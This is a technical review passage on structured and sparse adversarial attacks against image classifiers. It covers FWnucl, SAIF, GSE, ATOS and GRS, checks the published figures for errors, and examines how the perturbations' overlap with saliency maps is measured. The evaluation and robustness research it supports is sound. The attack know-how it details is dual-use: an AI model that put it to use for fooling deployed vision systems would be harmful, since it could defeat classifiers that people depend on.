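The matrix u₁v₁ᵀ changes the pixel in row i and column j in proportion to the i-th entry of u₁ times the j-th entry of v₁. It leaves a pixel unchanged only if one of those entries is zero, which is rare for the gradient of a photograph. On a 32 × 32 channel, 64 numbers describe the whole matrix, yet it can change all 1,024 pixels. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang report an average of 1,022.5 changed pixels out of 1,024 on CIFAR-10 in the 2022 journal version of *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*.

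Low rank doesn't guarantee that these perturbations look blurred, since a checkerboard also has rank one. Kazemi and colleagues observed the blurring in their pictures and judged that it becomes visible above a radius of about 1 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

They also write that on ImageNet, projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit changed about 11 times as many pixels as FWnucl with a radius of 1, which suggests that FWnucl's perturbations have compact support. Rounding may account for much of this difference. FWnucl's average ℓ2 norm at that radius was 0.69 on a standard ResNet-50. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 picture, that would change each value by 0.45 of a brightness level, which rounding to whole levels would erase. The surviving pixels are those that changed most, so their position has some meaning, but nobody has shown that changing only those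 pixels would fool the classifier.

### One block per step, and which block

The group version limits the sum of the blocks' nuclear norms. If a block receives a share r of the limit, the best it can do is lower the linearised loss by r times the largest singular value of its own part of the gradient. All of ρ should therefore go to the block where that singular value is highest, and each step adds one rank-one layer inside one block. (For a group lasso limit, the same argument selects the group whose gradient has the largest ℓ2 norm.)

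The main text of Kazemi and colleagues' 2020 preprint has a different rule, which chooses the block whose gradient has the largest nuclear norm. Two blocks are enough to show that the rules can disagree:

| Gradient in the block | Nuclear norm | Largest singular value | Best fall in linearised loss, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| diag(2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The published rule selects by nuclear norm, so it picks the second block and achieves two thirds of the possible decrease. For n × n blocks, it can achieve as little as 1/n of the possible decrease. The preprint's appendix supports the other rule. It gives the dual norm, which measures the largest decrease the constraint allows, and for the nuclear norm this is the largest singular value over all the blocks. The 2022 version still selects by nuclear norm in both formulas.

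The error can also stop the search. FWnucl's step size is proportional to the predicted fall in the loss, with negative values set to zero. If the perturbation is already at full strength in the first block and the rule proposes the second, the loss is predicted to rise, so the step size is zero and the perturbation doesn't move. The error also biases the perturbation's location, which is more serious for anyone interpreting the pattern. The nuclear rule favours blocks where the gradient is spread over many layers, and it can pass over a block with one strong, simple pattern. The formulas alone don't show which rule the experiments used, so anyone reusing the attack would need to check the code.

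Block weights also influence where the perturbation falls. With a weight w on each block, the correct rule compares σ₁/w across blocks, so halving a block's weight doubles its score. Kazemi and colleagues suggest lower weights where the picture varies more, because changes are harder to see there. They show ImageNet photographs in which the group version, with weights based on local variance, keeps the blurring near the object. Objects often have more texture than their backgrounds, so the weights may have put the changes there regardless of the classifier.

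### What FWnucl achieved

Kazemi and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, usually for 20 steps, and on 4,000 ImageNet photographs for 100 steps. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 19.7%, 1.6% and 0.2% at radii of 1, 3 and 5. Other researchers later found lower success rates in their tests.

FWnucl did particularly well against an ImageNet network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, reducing accuracy from 50.0% to 6.6% with an average ℓ2 norm of 5.80. Projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit left accuracy at 34.5% with a norm of 5.90, but this was the kind of attack the network had been trained to resist. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks, FWnucl's advantage disappeared. It left accuracy at 32.6% with an average norm of 1.64, while AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, left 33.7% with a norm of 1.

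The group version is more useful for studying regions. These are its results on the same CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 with 90% accuracy on clean pictures:

| Attack | Radius | Accuracy left | Pixels changed | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FWnucl | 1 | 32.6% | 1,022.5 | 1.64 |
| Group version | 1 | 74.5% | 148 | 0.82 |
| Group version | 3 | 34.6% | 225 | 2.02 |

At equal radius, the group version fails far more often. This is expected when the weights are equal, because the blocks' nuclear norms add up to at least the nuclear norm of the whole matrix, so the same radius constrains the group version more tightly. Comparing the two at similar accuracy is fairer, and there the group version changed about a fifth of the pixels but had a 23% larger ℓ2 norm.

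Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the group version is sparser than other sparse attacks, including StrAttack. Their CIFAR-10 figures can't support this, because they list StrAttack's largest change as 2.05 on average, and no pixel can change by more than 1 on the scale they use for their own attack. On MNIST, an attack that searches over individual pixels changed fewer pixels than the group version.

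### SAIF's mask and magnitudes

Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, apply Frank–Wolfe to the factorisation that SAPF uses, a mask s multiplied entry by entry by magnitudes p. SAIF solves

minimise over s and p: L(x + s ⊙ p, t), with every entry of s between 0 and 1, the entries of s adding up to at most k, and no entry of p larger than ε.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed picture. The gradient for the magnitudes is then s ⊙ g, and the gradient for the mask is p ⊙ g. Both linear steps have simple solutions:

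- For the magnitudes, the best corner is −ε·sign(s ⊙ g). (The printed formula also adds the picture x, which would generally break the limit.)
- For the mask, the best corner has a 1 at the k entries where p ⊙ g is most negative and 0 elsewhere. If fewer than k entries are negative, only those get a 1.

For example, if g = (−4, 3, 1) and p = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), then p ⊙ g = (−0.4, −0.3, 0.1), and with k = 1 the mask moves towards (1, 0, 0). SAIF moves s and p towards their corners at the same time, with a step size of 1/(2ʳ√(t + 1)) at iteration t, and raises r until the loss falls.

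The starting point matters more than the paper suggests. If a value's mask entry and magnitude both start at zero, both gradients are also zero, so the value can never become part of the perturbation. Starting with non-zero magnitudes everywhere avoids this.

The parameter k limits the sum of the mask's entries, not the number of changed values. With k = 1, averaging the corner masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (½, ½), which meets the limit but changes two values. The published algorithm has no final step that reduces the mask to k nonzero entries, so an investigator should count the changed values in the result.

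SAIF selects individual colour values, and nothing in its optimization problem encourages them to cluster. A grouped version would need one mask variable per group. Its linear step would sum p ⊙ g within each group and select the k groups with the most negative sums.

### SAIF's success rates

Imtiaz and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 and ResNet50 with 5,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing 100 steps, although about 20 were usually enough. These are success rates for random targets on Inception-v3, with the limit on each change in brightness levels:

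| Limit ε | Limit k | SAIF | Homotopy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 200 | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| 255 | 600 | 100% | 91.0% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 44.8% | 30.1% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 100% | 85.0% |

SAIF took 15 seconds per image, compared with 1,500 for the homotopy attack and 1,142 for SAPF. The size of its lead is less certain, because the homotopy attack was probably misconfigured. It scored 0% on ResNet50 in every setting, even where each change could be as large as the full brightness range, yet it always succeeded on another network.

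SAIF reports a surprisingly high untargeted success rate of 91.2% on CIFAR-10 with k = 1 and no effective limit on the size of the change. When Korotkova and Katrutsa changed one colour value by up to 64 levels, their network's accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The different networks and limits could explain the gap, but so could a fractional mask that changes many values.

Without the mask, SAIF changed every colour value, as expected, because each corner of the ℓ∞ ball changes every value by ε. Replacing cross-entropy with a Carlini–Wagner loss slightly lowered the success rate, for example from 100% to 97.8% at ε = 255 and k = 600. Carlini and Wagner had difficulty weighting cross-entropy, but this problem doesn't arise with Frank–Wolfe because multiplying the gradient by a positive constant doesn't change which corner the method selects.

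### SAIF's interpretability claims

Imtiaz and colleagues published a journal version in 2025 that still describes SAIF's perturbations as highly interpretable. The numerical evidence for this in the 2022 version is how much the perturbations overlap with the boxes that human annotators drew around the main object. The score is the number of changed pixels inside the box divided by the number of pixels that are changed, inside the box, or both. SAIF scored 0.126 in untargeted attacks and 0.118 in targeted ones, while three other sparse attacks scored between 0.001 and 0.006.

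This score mostly measures how many pixels an attack changes. If a box covers a quarter of a 299 × 299 picture, an attack that changes 2,000 pixels can score at most 2,000/22,350 = 0.089, and one that changes 200 can score at most 0.009. (The paper gives k as 200 in one place and 2,000 in another.) The rival attacks could therefore have placed most of their changes on the object and still scored close to zero. SAIF's average is above both maximums, so either many boxes were much smaller or its perturbations changed more than k pixels. A better test would compare the share of changed pixels inside the box with the box's share of the picture.

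Imtiaz and colleagues also noticed that when they attacked pictures of animals, the changes gathered on the face if the target class was another animal and on the body if it was an object. They base this on visual inspection of a few examples, but it fits their explanation that a targeted attack adds features of the target class, as in the earlier example of the ostrich and the unicycle.

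## Checking that the search succeeded

A perturbation can show which regions a classifier is sensitive to only if the search that produced it succeeded. A wrong label doesn't establish this, because a solver can cause one while changing several times as much of the input as necessary. Papers therefore also report the perturbation's size, spread and strength, and which attack ranks best often depends on the measure used.

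### What the measures count

The success rate is the share of attempts that produce the required label. A fair test uses only pictures that the classifier labels correctly to begin with, because an untargeted attack on any other picture succeeds without changing anything. Papers on structured attacks report some or all of these other measures:

- the number of changed pixels
- the number of connected clusters of changed pixels
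- the number of small overlapping windows that contain any change, usually 8 × 8 squares one pixel apart
- the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation
- the time per picture, which depends on the hardware and on how many pictures the attack processes at once

All but the last of these figures are usually averaged over successful attempts only, which favours attacks that fail on difficult pictures. Suppose an attack must change 100 pixels to fool the classifier on one picture and 1,000 on another. An attack that succeeds on both averages 550 changed pixels, while one that succeeds only on the first averages 100 and so looks sparser. It is fairer to compare two attacks on the pictures where both succeed.

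A perturbation with fewer changed pixels can also touch more windows. In this sketch the windows are 2 × 2 squares and # marks a changed pixel:

```
4 pixels, 9 windows      3 pixels, 12 windows

 . . . . . . .            . . . . . . .
 . . . . . . .            . # . . . . .
 . . # # . . .            . . . . . . .
 . . # # . . .            . . . . . # .
 . . . . . . .            . . . . . . .
 . . . . . . .            . . # . . . .
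 . . . . . . .            . . . . . . .
```

Away from the border, a solid a × b block of pixels touches (a + n − 1)(b + n − 1) windows of n × n pixels. With 8 × 8 windows, a 10 × 10 block has 100 pixels and touches 289 windows, whereas ten pixels spaced at least eight rows apart touch 640.

The measures can rank even two settings of the same attack differently. When Sadiku and colleagues lengthened the first phase of GSE from 10 iterations to 100, the number of changed pixels rose by 14%, from 1,260 to 1,433, while the number of windows fell by 25%, from 3,529 to 2,656. The longer phase is therefore better for finding a few compact regions, but not for changing as few pixels as possible.

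The number of clusters is misleading on its own, because a perturbation that changes the entire picture has only one cluster. The ℓ2 norm and the pixel count can also rank attacks differently. On 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, GSE changed fewer pixels on average than SAPF (42.5 versus 87.3) but had a larger ℓ2 norm (0.76 versus 0.41).

### Two benchmarks of structured solvers

Sadiku and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet50 with 10,000 ImageNet photographs:

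| | Success rate | Pixels | Clusters | Windows | ℓ2 norm | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSE | 100% | 1,629 | 8.4 | 3,428 | 1.50 | 3.2 |
| StrAttack | 100% | 7,265 | 15.3 | 11,693 | 2.31 | 15.2 |
| FWnucl | 47.4% | 13,760 | 3.8 | 16,345 | 1.81 | 9.9 |

GSE is better than StrAttack here, since both always succeeded and GSE did better on every other measure. FWnucl had the fewest clusters, but it failed on more than half of the photographs, and its averages exclude those failures.

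GSE's lead was much smaller in targeted attacks on the same network. With random targets, GSE changed 12,014 pixels and StrAttack changed 15,071. On a WideResNet for CIFAR-10, GSE succeeded in 94.8% of attacks with random targets, compared with 98.8% for StrAttack.

Some percentages in the GSE paper do not match its tables. The text gives the share of pixels that GSE changed in the ResNet50 test as 0.5%, but 1,629 of 299 × 299 pixels is 1.8%. The 38.4% improvement in the number of windows given in the abstract for targeted attacks on ImageNet compares GSE with FWnucl on a vision transformer, where FWnucl succeeded in only 11.2% of attempts. Against StrAttack, which always succeeded, the improvement was 65.8% on the transformer and 20% on ResNet50. The reported 70.2% improvement for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 is also relative to FWnucl, and the improvement over StrAttack is 58.6%.

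Heshmati and colleagues compared GSE with their own attack, ATOS, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ATOS always succeeded, and GSE succeeded in at least 98.4% of attempts:

| Network and target | GSE pixels | GSE windows | ATOS pixels | ATOS windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, any wrong label | 558 | 1,392 | 666 | 998 |
| ResNet152, least likely label | 2,953 | 5,830 | 1,957 | 2,261 |
| ViT, any wrong label | 374 | 1,107 | 860 | 860 |
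| ViT, least likely label | 2,325 | 5,113 | 2,644 | 2,644 |

In the first row, GSE changed fewer pixels but touched more windows, which is a real example of the effect in the sketch. Heshmati and colleagues write that ATOS changed the fewest pixels in most cases. Counting their two CIFAR-10 tests, ATOS changed fewer pixels than GSE in three of six tests.

The entries with equal numbers of pixels and windows are probably mistakes. Away from the border, a solid square touches the fewest windows for a given number of pixels, and a square of 860 pixels touches about 1,320. The numbers can match if a rectangular patch sits in a corner of the picture, but an exact match between averages over 1,000 photographs is very unlikely. The averages also match in a separate test that limited the strength of the changes, where the paper gives 9,324 for both of StrAttack's averages and 3,455 for both of ATOS's.

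Even the ResNet152 entries for ATOS are surprisingly low. A single 666-pixel square away from the border touches about 1,076 windows, more than the reported 998, and a 1,957-pixel square touches about 2,625, more than the reported 2,261. The averages could be lower if the perturbations varied greatly in size or often lay at the border, but the perturbations would still have to be unusually compact. Heshmati and colleagues have released their code, so anyone who relies on ATOS's lead in window counts can recount the windows.

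Settings also affect these comparisons. Sadiku and colleagues searched for settings that made GSE sparse, but ran StrAttack with its published settings and FWnucl with a fixed radius. Heshmati and colleagues tuned the competing attacks as well, which is fairer, though they still had an interest in the result. The homotopy attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture in Sadiku and colleagues' test and on 63% in Heshmati and colleagues' test, but the two tests also used different networks.

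*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* is a better model for such comparisons. It tests GRS, an attack on single pixels, using different pictures from those used to choose the settings, and runs most rival attacks from their official code. For each pair of attacks, it also counts the pictures on which only one succeeded, which gives a sharper comparison than two separate success rates.

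### Signs of a failed search

In the mildest failure, the perturbation's support includes many pixels whose changes are too small to matter. Sadiku and colleagues count a pixel as changed if the perturbation alters any of its colour values at all, so a change of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5, even though rounding to whole brightness levels removes the smaller change. A sharp drop in the pixel count after rounding indicates this problem, which can be fixed by counting changes only in the rounded picture.

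Rounding can also restore the original label, so ATOS checks the rounded picture and restarts if necessary. Another option is to keep the support and search again with a positive κ, the margin in the Carlini–Wagner loss. The margin allows for small rounding errors but makes the perturbation slightly stronger.

If the penalty is too high, the perturbation disappears. Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (2024), ran into this problem while training a generator, a neural network that takes a photograph and outputs a perturbation in one pass. With a high weight on sparsity, every position switched off after a few training iterations. With a low weight, the perturbation was not sparse enough. They solved this by training first without the sparsity penalty and then with it. For a single picture, an investigator can similarly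 find any working perturbation first, then raise the penalty gradually. A penalty that is only slightly too high is harder to notice, because the attack fails on the difficult pictures and the perturbations on the rest look very sparse on average.

A poor local minimum is even harder to recognise, because the label still changes and the perturbation may look reasonable. The best sign is that another run finds a much smaller support. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives some evidence that restarts are worth the computation. For an earlier version of GRS, two runs of 10,000 steps from different random starts beat a single run of 23,000 steps on 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 configurations.

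GSE and ATOS both start from a zero perturbation, so rerunning them with the same settings gives much the same result. A useful restart must start from a small random perturbation or use slightly different settings. The investigator can then fix each support, search again without the group penalty, and keep the best result. If several runs find different supports of about the same size, the search may have worked every time, and the classifier may have several sensitive regions.

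Finally, the gradient may be misleading when an attack makes large changes. Let v be the change to one pixel's three colour values, and let λ here stand for how fast the gradient can change as that pixel changes. The gap between the predicted and the actual change in the logits' margin is then at most

λ‖v‖₂² / 2.

If each of a pixel's three colour values can change by up to 1, ‖v‖₂² can reach 3 and the error can reach 1.5λ. Limiting each change to 0.05 divides the maximum error by 400 but the predicted effect by only 20. Single-pixel predictions are therefore more reliable for attacks that make small changes, although the errors can still add up when an attack changes hundreds of pixels at once.

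The errors are large in practice. On five ImageNet networks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports correlations between −0.21 and 0.04 between the gradient's predictions and the actual effects of fully changing one more pixel. On two of the networks, changing the pixels the gradient ranked highest raised the correct label's lead on average, although the gradient predicted a decrease. The gradient was much better at ranking which changed pixels an attack could restore with the least loss, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.65. This suggests that it is safer to use the gradient to remove pixels from a support than to add them, at least when the changes are strong.

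An investigator can detect the problem by recording the predicted and actual change in the loss at each step. GRS addresses it by accepting a step only if the loss actually improves. Without this rule, the attack left 9 to 29 percentage points more pictures correctly classified.

### An ungrouped attack as a baseline

Comparing the structured attack with a strong attack that changes pixels individually can expose failures that the structured solver's output doesn't show. If the structured attack fails on a photograph but the individual-pixel attack succeeds by changing a few pixels, the classifier is vulnerable on that photograph, and the structured attack failed because of either its solver or its constraints.

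The ungrouped result also sets an upper limit on the number of groups a structured attack needs. If the ungrouped attack changes k pixels, those pixels lie in at most k squares of any fixed grid, so changing only those squares is enough to fool the classifier. A solver that uses more squares has missed a better solution. The comparison requires both attacks to have the same target and the same limits on pixel values. StrAttack's perturbations for Inception v3 aimed at particular labels and had to stay weak, so an untargeted attack with strong changes would not be a fair comparison.

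The best ungrouped attacks need to change very few pixels. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a standard ResNet50 still labelled correctly after each attack in the GRS paper's tests. Sparse-RS is the gradient-free random search in the standard ensemble.

| Pixels allowed | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23.9% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
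| 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Changing 100 of the 50,176 pixels (0.2%) was therefore enough to fool the network on almost every photograph. The regions of 1,629 pixels that GSE found on another ResNet50 are much larger than the minimum needed to fool such a network, though GSE is also designed to keep the changes weak and close together.

GRS is a good default because it uses less than half the compute of the full ensemble and was stronger or within one percentage point of it on 17 of 18 main settings. It still misses some perturbations. On a transformer trained to resist attacks, with 50 pixels allowed, 26.4% of the photographs kept the correct label under GRS and 28.4% under the ensemble, but only 23.4% kept it under both. An investigator with enough compute should run both, since the classifier is not proven safe if either one fails to find a perturbation.

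Gradient-free attacks are particularly useful when training makes a classifier's gradients misleading. When each attack could change 20 pixels, a CIFAR-10 network trained on Sparse-PGD's perturbations still classified at least 75% of the images correctly under Sparse-PGD, but 35.2% under Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients.

These attacks need a pixel limit set in advance, so finding the minimum number of pixels means repeating them with different limits. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) searches for the minimum directly, using a smooth approximation of the ℓ0 norm and adjusting the trade-off between sparsity and success as it runs. In the GRS paper's test with 50 pixels, the standard ResNet50 still labelled 5.7% of photographs correctly after the σ-zero attack. σ-zero did much worse on robust CIFAR-10 networks, which still labelled 19% to 37% of images correctly, compared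 with 3% to 12% for GRS. A practical approach is to use σ-zero for a first estimate and then see whether GRS succeeds with fewer pixels.

Older baselines are too weak to show whether a search succeeded. PGD₀, which keeps the k most useful pixels after each gradient step, left 48.2% of photographs correctly labelled in the same ResNet50 test. *SegPAR* attributes this weakness to poor local optima. Both the GSE and ATOS papers compare their attacks with PGD₀, and Heshmati and colleagues call it one of the strongest pixel-wise attacks available. Their own pixel-wise version changed 98 pixels on ResNet152, against 393 for PGD₀, but beating PGD₀ is weak evidence that it comes close to the minimum.

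*Sparse-PGD* also covers structured perturbations, so it could be a second structured solver as well as an ungrouped baseline. Using it in both roles would help show whether a region depends on the search method.

### Transfer to other classifiers

Another common check is whether a perturbation made for one network also fools others. The transfer test that Xu and colleagues ran for StrAttack, which used 1,000 targeted perturbations and counted a target label in the top five predictions as a success, also included IFGSM, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient and changes nearly every pixel. These are the success rates of perturbations made for Inception v3:

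| Second network | StrAttack | Carlini–Wagner | IFGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v2 | 28% | 25% | 27% |
| Inception v4 | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| ResNet50 | 25% | 23% | 27% |
| ResNet152 | 25% | 23% | 19% |
| DenseNet121 | 26% | 15% | 16% |
| DenseNet161 | 25% | 15% | 19% |

StrAttack's lead over Carlini–Wagner is clear only on the two DenseNets. On the other four networks, the lead is two or three percentage points, and the standard error of such a difference is about two points with 1,000 attempts per attack. All the rates are well above chance, since a random wrong label would be among the top five less than 1% of the time.

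Sadiku and colleagues found lower transfer rates between ResNet50, VGG19 and Swin-V2-B, a transformer. GSE's targeted perturbations succeeded on a second network in 4% to 18% of cases, and StrAttack's in 4% to 20%. FWnucl transferred better than GSE in all six pairings, although it often failed on the network it was attacking. It changed more pixels than GSE in all of the paper's other tests, so more compact perturbations did not transfer better here.

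The transfer rates also depended heavily on the second network. GSE's perturbations for ResNet50 fooled VGG19 in 15.4% of cases, but those for VGG19 fooled ResNet50 in only 5.0%. If transfer measured only how much two networks rely on the same regions, the rates in the two directions should be similar.

Ming and colleagues designed their generator for transfer. It divides the picture into squares and uses Grad-CAM, a method that combines a network's internal features with their gradients, to estimate how important each area is to the classification. It scores each square by the ℓ2 norm of its importance values and selects the top 60%. Guided by the selected squares, the generator then learns which pixels to change and by how much. The researchers train it using one network, called the surrogate, and measure its success on others.

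These are the average untargeted success rates on three other networks, with each change limited to 10 brightness levels. TSAA is an earlier generator that doesn't use groups, and PGD₀ makes a separate perturbation for each picture. All three attacks changed about 14% of the picture with the Inception-v3 surrogate and about 10% with ResNet50.

| Surrogate | Ming and colleagues | TSAA | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
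| Inception-v3 | 48.0% | 41.6% | 10.2% |
| ResNet50 | 39.1% | 33.3% | 17.9% |

Most of the improvement over PGD₀ comes from using a generator, since TSAA achieves most of it without any groups. Training on many photographs probably teaches a generator patterns that disrupt networks in general. Adding the groups and the importance map raised the average fooling rate by another six points, but didn't help against every network. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, TSAA fooled DenseNet161 51.2% of the time, while the grouped generator fooled it 44.9% of the time.

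Ming and colleagues also found that their perturbations concentrated in the important regions and looked more alike across surrogates than TSAA's. But the importance map guides the generator towards those regions, so the concentration is partly a result of the method's design. TSAA's perturbations for ResNet50 had nearly the opposite distribution, with more of the change in regions that Grad-CAM rated as less important, and they still transferred well. A perturbation can therefore transfer well without concentrating in the regions that such a map marks as important.

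If a perturbation transfers, the second network is also sensitive to that pattern in that position. The two networks may still respond to different parts of the pattern, or the pattern may be disruptive almost anywhere in the image. Moving the pattern to another part of the image would help distinguish these possibilities.

If a perturbation fools one network but not another, that is weak evidence that the two rely on different regions. The second network may be just as sensitive to the region but need different colour values there. To test this, an investigator can keep the same pixels and search for new colour values that fool the second network. An investigator can also make a separate perturbation for each network and compare which pixels they change. Overlap is further evidence that both networks are sensitive to the same region, provided it is larger than would be expected between two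 random sets of pixels of the same size and shape.

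## Measuring overlap with saliency maps

After a search finds a successful structured perturbation, researchers usually interpret its position by comparing it with a saliency map, which gives each pixel or location a score meant to show its importance to the classifier's output. If most of the perturbation falls where the scores are high, they call the attack interpretable or explainable.

Most of these comparisons use either the adversarial saliency map, which combines gradients, or the class activation map, which locates the features that support a class. The two maps can highlight different regions of the same photograph because they measure different things.

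### The adversarial saliency map

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) introduced the adversarial saliency map as part of an attack, to choose the next input value to raise. A value gets a positive score only if raising it makes the target class more probable and the other classes, taken together, less probable. The score is then the product of the two rates of change, ignoring signs. Because probabilities add up to 1, the two conditions are equivalent and the two rates are equal in size, so the score is the square of the target's rate of change.

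The conditions become separate in the version that Xu and colleagues use for StrAttack, which replaces probabilities with logits. To save computation on ImageNet's thousand classes, it considers only the target and the true label. Let gₜ be the derivative of the target's logit with respect to one colour value, and g₀ the derivative of the true label's logit. The map at that value is

gₜ·|g₀| if gₜ ≥ 0 and g₀ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

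In describing the map, Sadiku and colleagues write "or" where this formula has "and". An example with four colour values shows the difference. The last column is the perturbation used earlier to illustrate the norms.

| Colour value | gₜ | g₀ | Map with "and" | Map with "or" | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 6 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
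| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Sadiku and colleagues define the map as non-negative, but "or" gives value 4 a negative score, so "or" is probably a misprint. It also gives value 2 a positive score, even though raising that value helps the true label more than the target. Anyone recomputing their results should use the 2015 definition, which rejects a value if either condition fails.

The correct formula is limited because its map covers only increases, so value 3 scores zero. Yet lowering value 3 by 0.4 raises the target's logit by 0.8 and reduces the true label's by 1.2, which closes the gap between them by 2.0, compared with only 1.5 for the change to value 1. The 2015 paper defines a matching map for decreases, which would give value 3 a score of 6. The formulas in the StrAttack and GSE papers use only the map for increases, although both attacks can also lower colour values.

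### The class activation map

The class activation map comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It suits networks whose last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of features, and which then pool each feature over the whole grid and compute the logits as weighted sums of the results. If fₖ(x, y) is the strength of feature k at grid location (x, y) and wₖ is its weight for a class, the class's logit is

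the sum over k of wₖ × (the sum over all locations of fₖ(x, y)).

Changing the order of the sums gives the map:

M(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + …

For example, if two features have strengths 3 and 1 at some location and weights 2 and −1 for "ladybug", the map's value there is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The values at all locations add up to the logit. The investigator enlarges the map to the size of the photograph to compare them.

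The map divides the logit exactly, but among grid locations rather than pixels. In the original GoogLeNet, one of the networks that Zhou and colleagues adapted, the grid is 7 × 7, so each location covers about 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. A feature can also respond to pixels outside its own cell. The outline of a highlighted area is therefore much less precise than the outline of a perturbation.

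Zhou and colleagues tested the map by using it to draw boxes around objects, in networks trained only on labels. On the test set of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, their best version failed to give a correct label and box within five guesses for 37.1% of photographs. AlexNet, an earlier network trained with boxes, failed for 34.2%. The map also depends on the class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. This is good evidence that the map finds objects and their parts, but it doesn't show that changing those pixels would change the label.

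### The interpretability score and its baseline

To turn a comparison into a number, Xu and colleagues mark the places where the map exceeds a threshold. If B is 1 at the marked places and 0 elsewhere, the interpretability score is

‖B ⊙ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂.

The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies in the marked area and 0 if none of it does. In the example with four colour values, the correct map marks only value 1, so the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Including the map for decreases would also mark value 3 and raise the score to 1.

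Readers can easily overestimate the overlap from this score because the ℓ2 norm involves a square root. A score of 0.6 means that 0.6² = 36% of the perturbation's squared size lies in the marked area. The unmarked area, which contains the other 64%, would score 0.8. A perturbation split equally between the two areas scores 0.71.

Published scores therefore need a baseline, which the attack papers don't supply. A perturbation spread evenly over the image has the same share of its squared size in the marked area as the area's share of the image. Its score is the square root of that share:

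| Share of the image marked | Score of an even perturbation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.32 |

The baseline is lower for a compact perturbation in a random place. If the map marks 30% of the image, a single changed pixel scores 1 in 30% of positions and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.30. Other randomly placed perturbations average between 0.30 and 0.55, depending on how compact they are. Averaging the squared scores removes this dependence, because the expected value is then 0.30 for every randomly placed perturbation (ignoring the image's borders).

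Photographs also tend to show their subject near the centre, so a perturbation concentrated there for any reason will overlap with most saliency maps. An investigator should therefore score each perturbation against the maps of other photographs as well as the map of its own. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence that the perturbation matches its own image.

For the adversarial saliency map, the percentile used as a threshold can misstate how much of the image is marked. If the signs of gₜ and g₀ were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, only a quarter of the values would have a score above zero. The 50th percentile would then be zero, so marking everything above it would mark 25% of the values instead of 50%, and the baseline would be 0.5 instead of 0.71. Papers that vary the percentile should therefore also report how much of the image each threshold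 marks.

### The published scores

Xu and colleagues computed the score for 500 ImageNet examples, using class activation maps of the true label. StrAttack averaged 0.77 and the Carlini–Wagner attack 0.65, which means that about 59% and 42% of the perturbation's squared size fell within the marked regions. They don't give the threshold alongside these figures. If the maps marked 30% of each image, as in the group's later paper, an even perturbation would score 0.55, and both attacks scored higher, StrAttack by a wide margin. If the maps marked 42%, the Carlini–Wagner attack would score no better than an even perturbation.

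StrAttack's lead was smaller with the adversarial saliency map. Xu and colleagues plotted the scores for thresholds from the 30th to the 90th percentile and concede that the improvement does not seem significant, but they point out that StrAttack achieves it with far fewer changed pixels. Having fewer changed pixels makes the pattern easier to look at, but it isn't additional evidence that the pattern is in the right place.

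In 2019, Xu and colleagues ran a broader test on 5,000 ImageNet examples, marking the top 30% of each map. They compared StrAttack with the Carlini–Wagner attack, IFGSM, and EAD, which penalises a mixture of the ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 norms. They used class activation maps, a variant of Grad-CAM called Grad-CAM++, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. StrAttack scored highest and IFGSM lowest. The choice of map made little difference, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the heavy overlap between the areas the maps mark, so agreement across the three maps adds little independent evidence.

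IFGSM is a useful baseline here because it changes almost every colour value by a similar amount. The square of the ratio between a perturbation's ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms gives a rough count of the values that account for most of it. From the average norms on the ResNet in this test, the count is about 183,000 of 268,203 for IFGSM, 69,000 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 9,000 for StrAttack and 800 for EAD. StrAttack scored highest even though EAD's perturbations are more concentrated, so concentration alone doesn't explain its lead. This suggests that penalising groups moves the perturbation towards the areas these maps mark.

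Xu and colleagues also scored each perturbation against the saliency map for the target label on the perturbed image. This comparison is partly circular, because the map highlights evidence for the target label that the attack itself created. Scores against maps of the original photograph are more informative.

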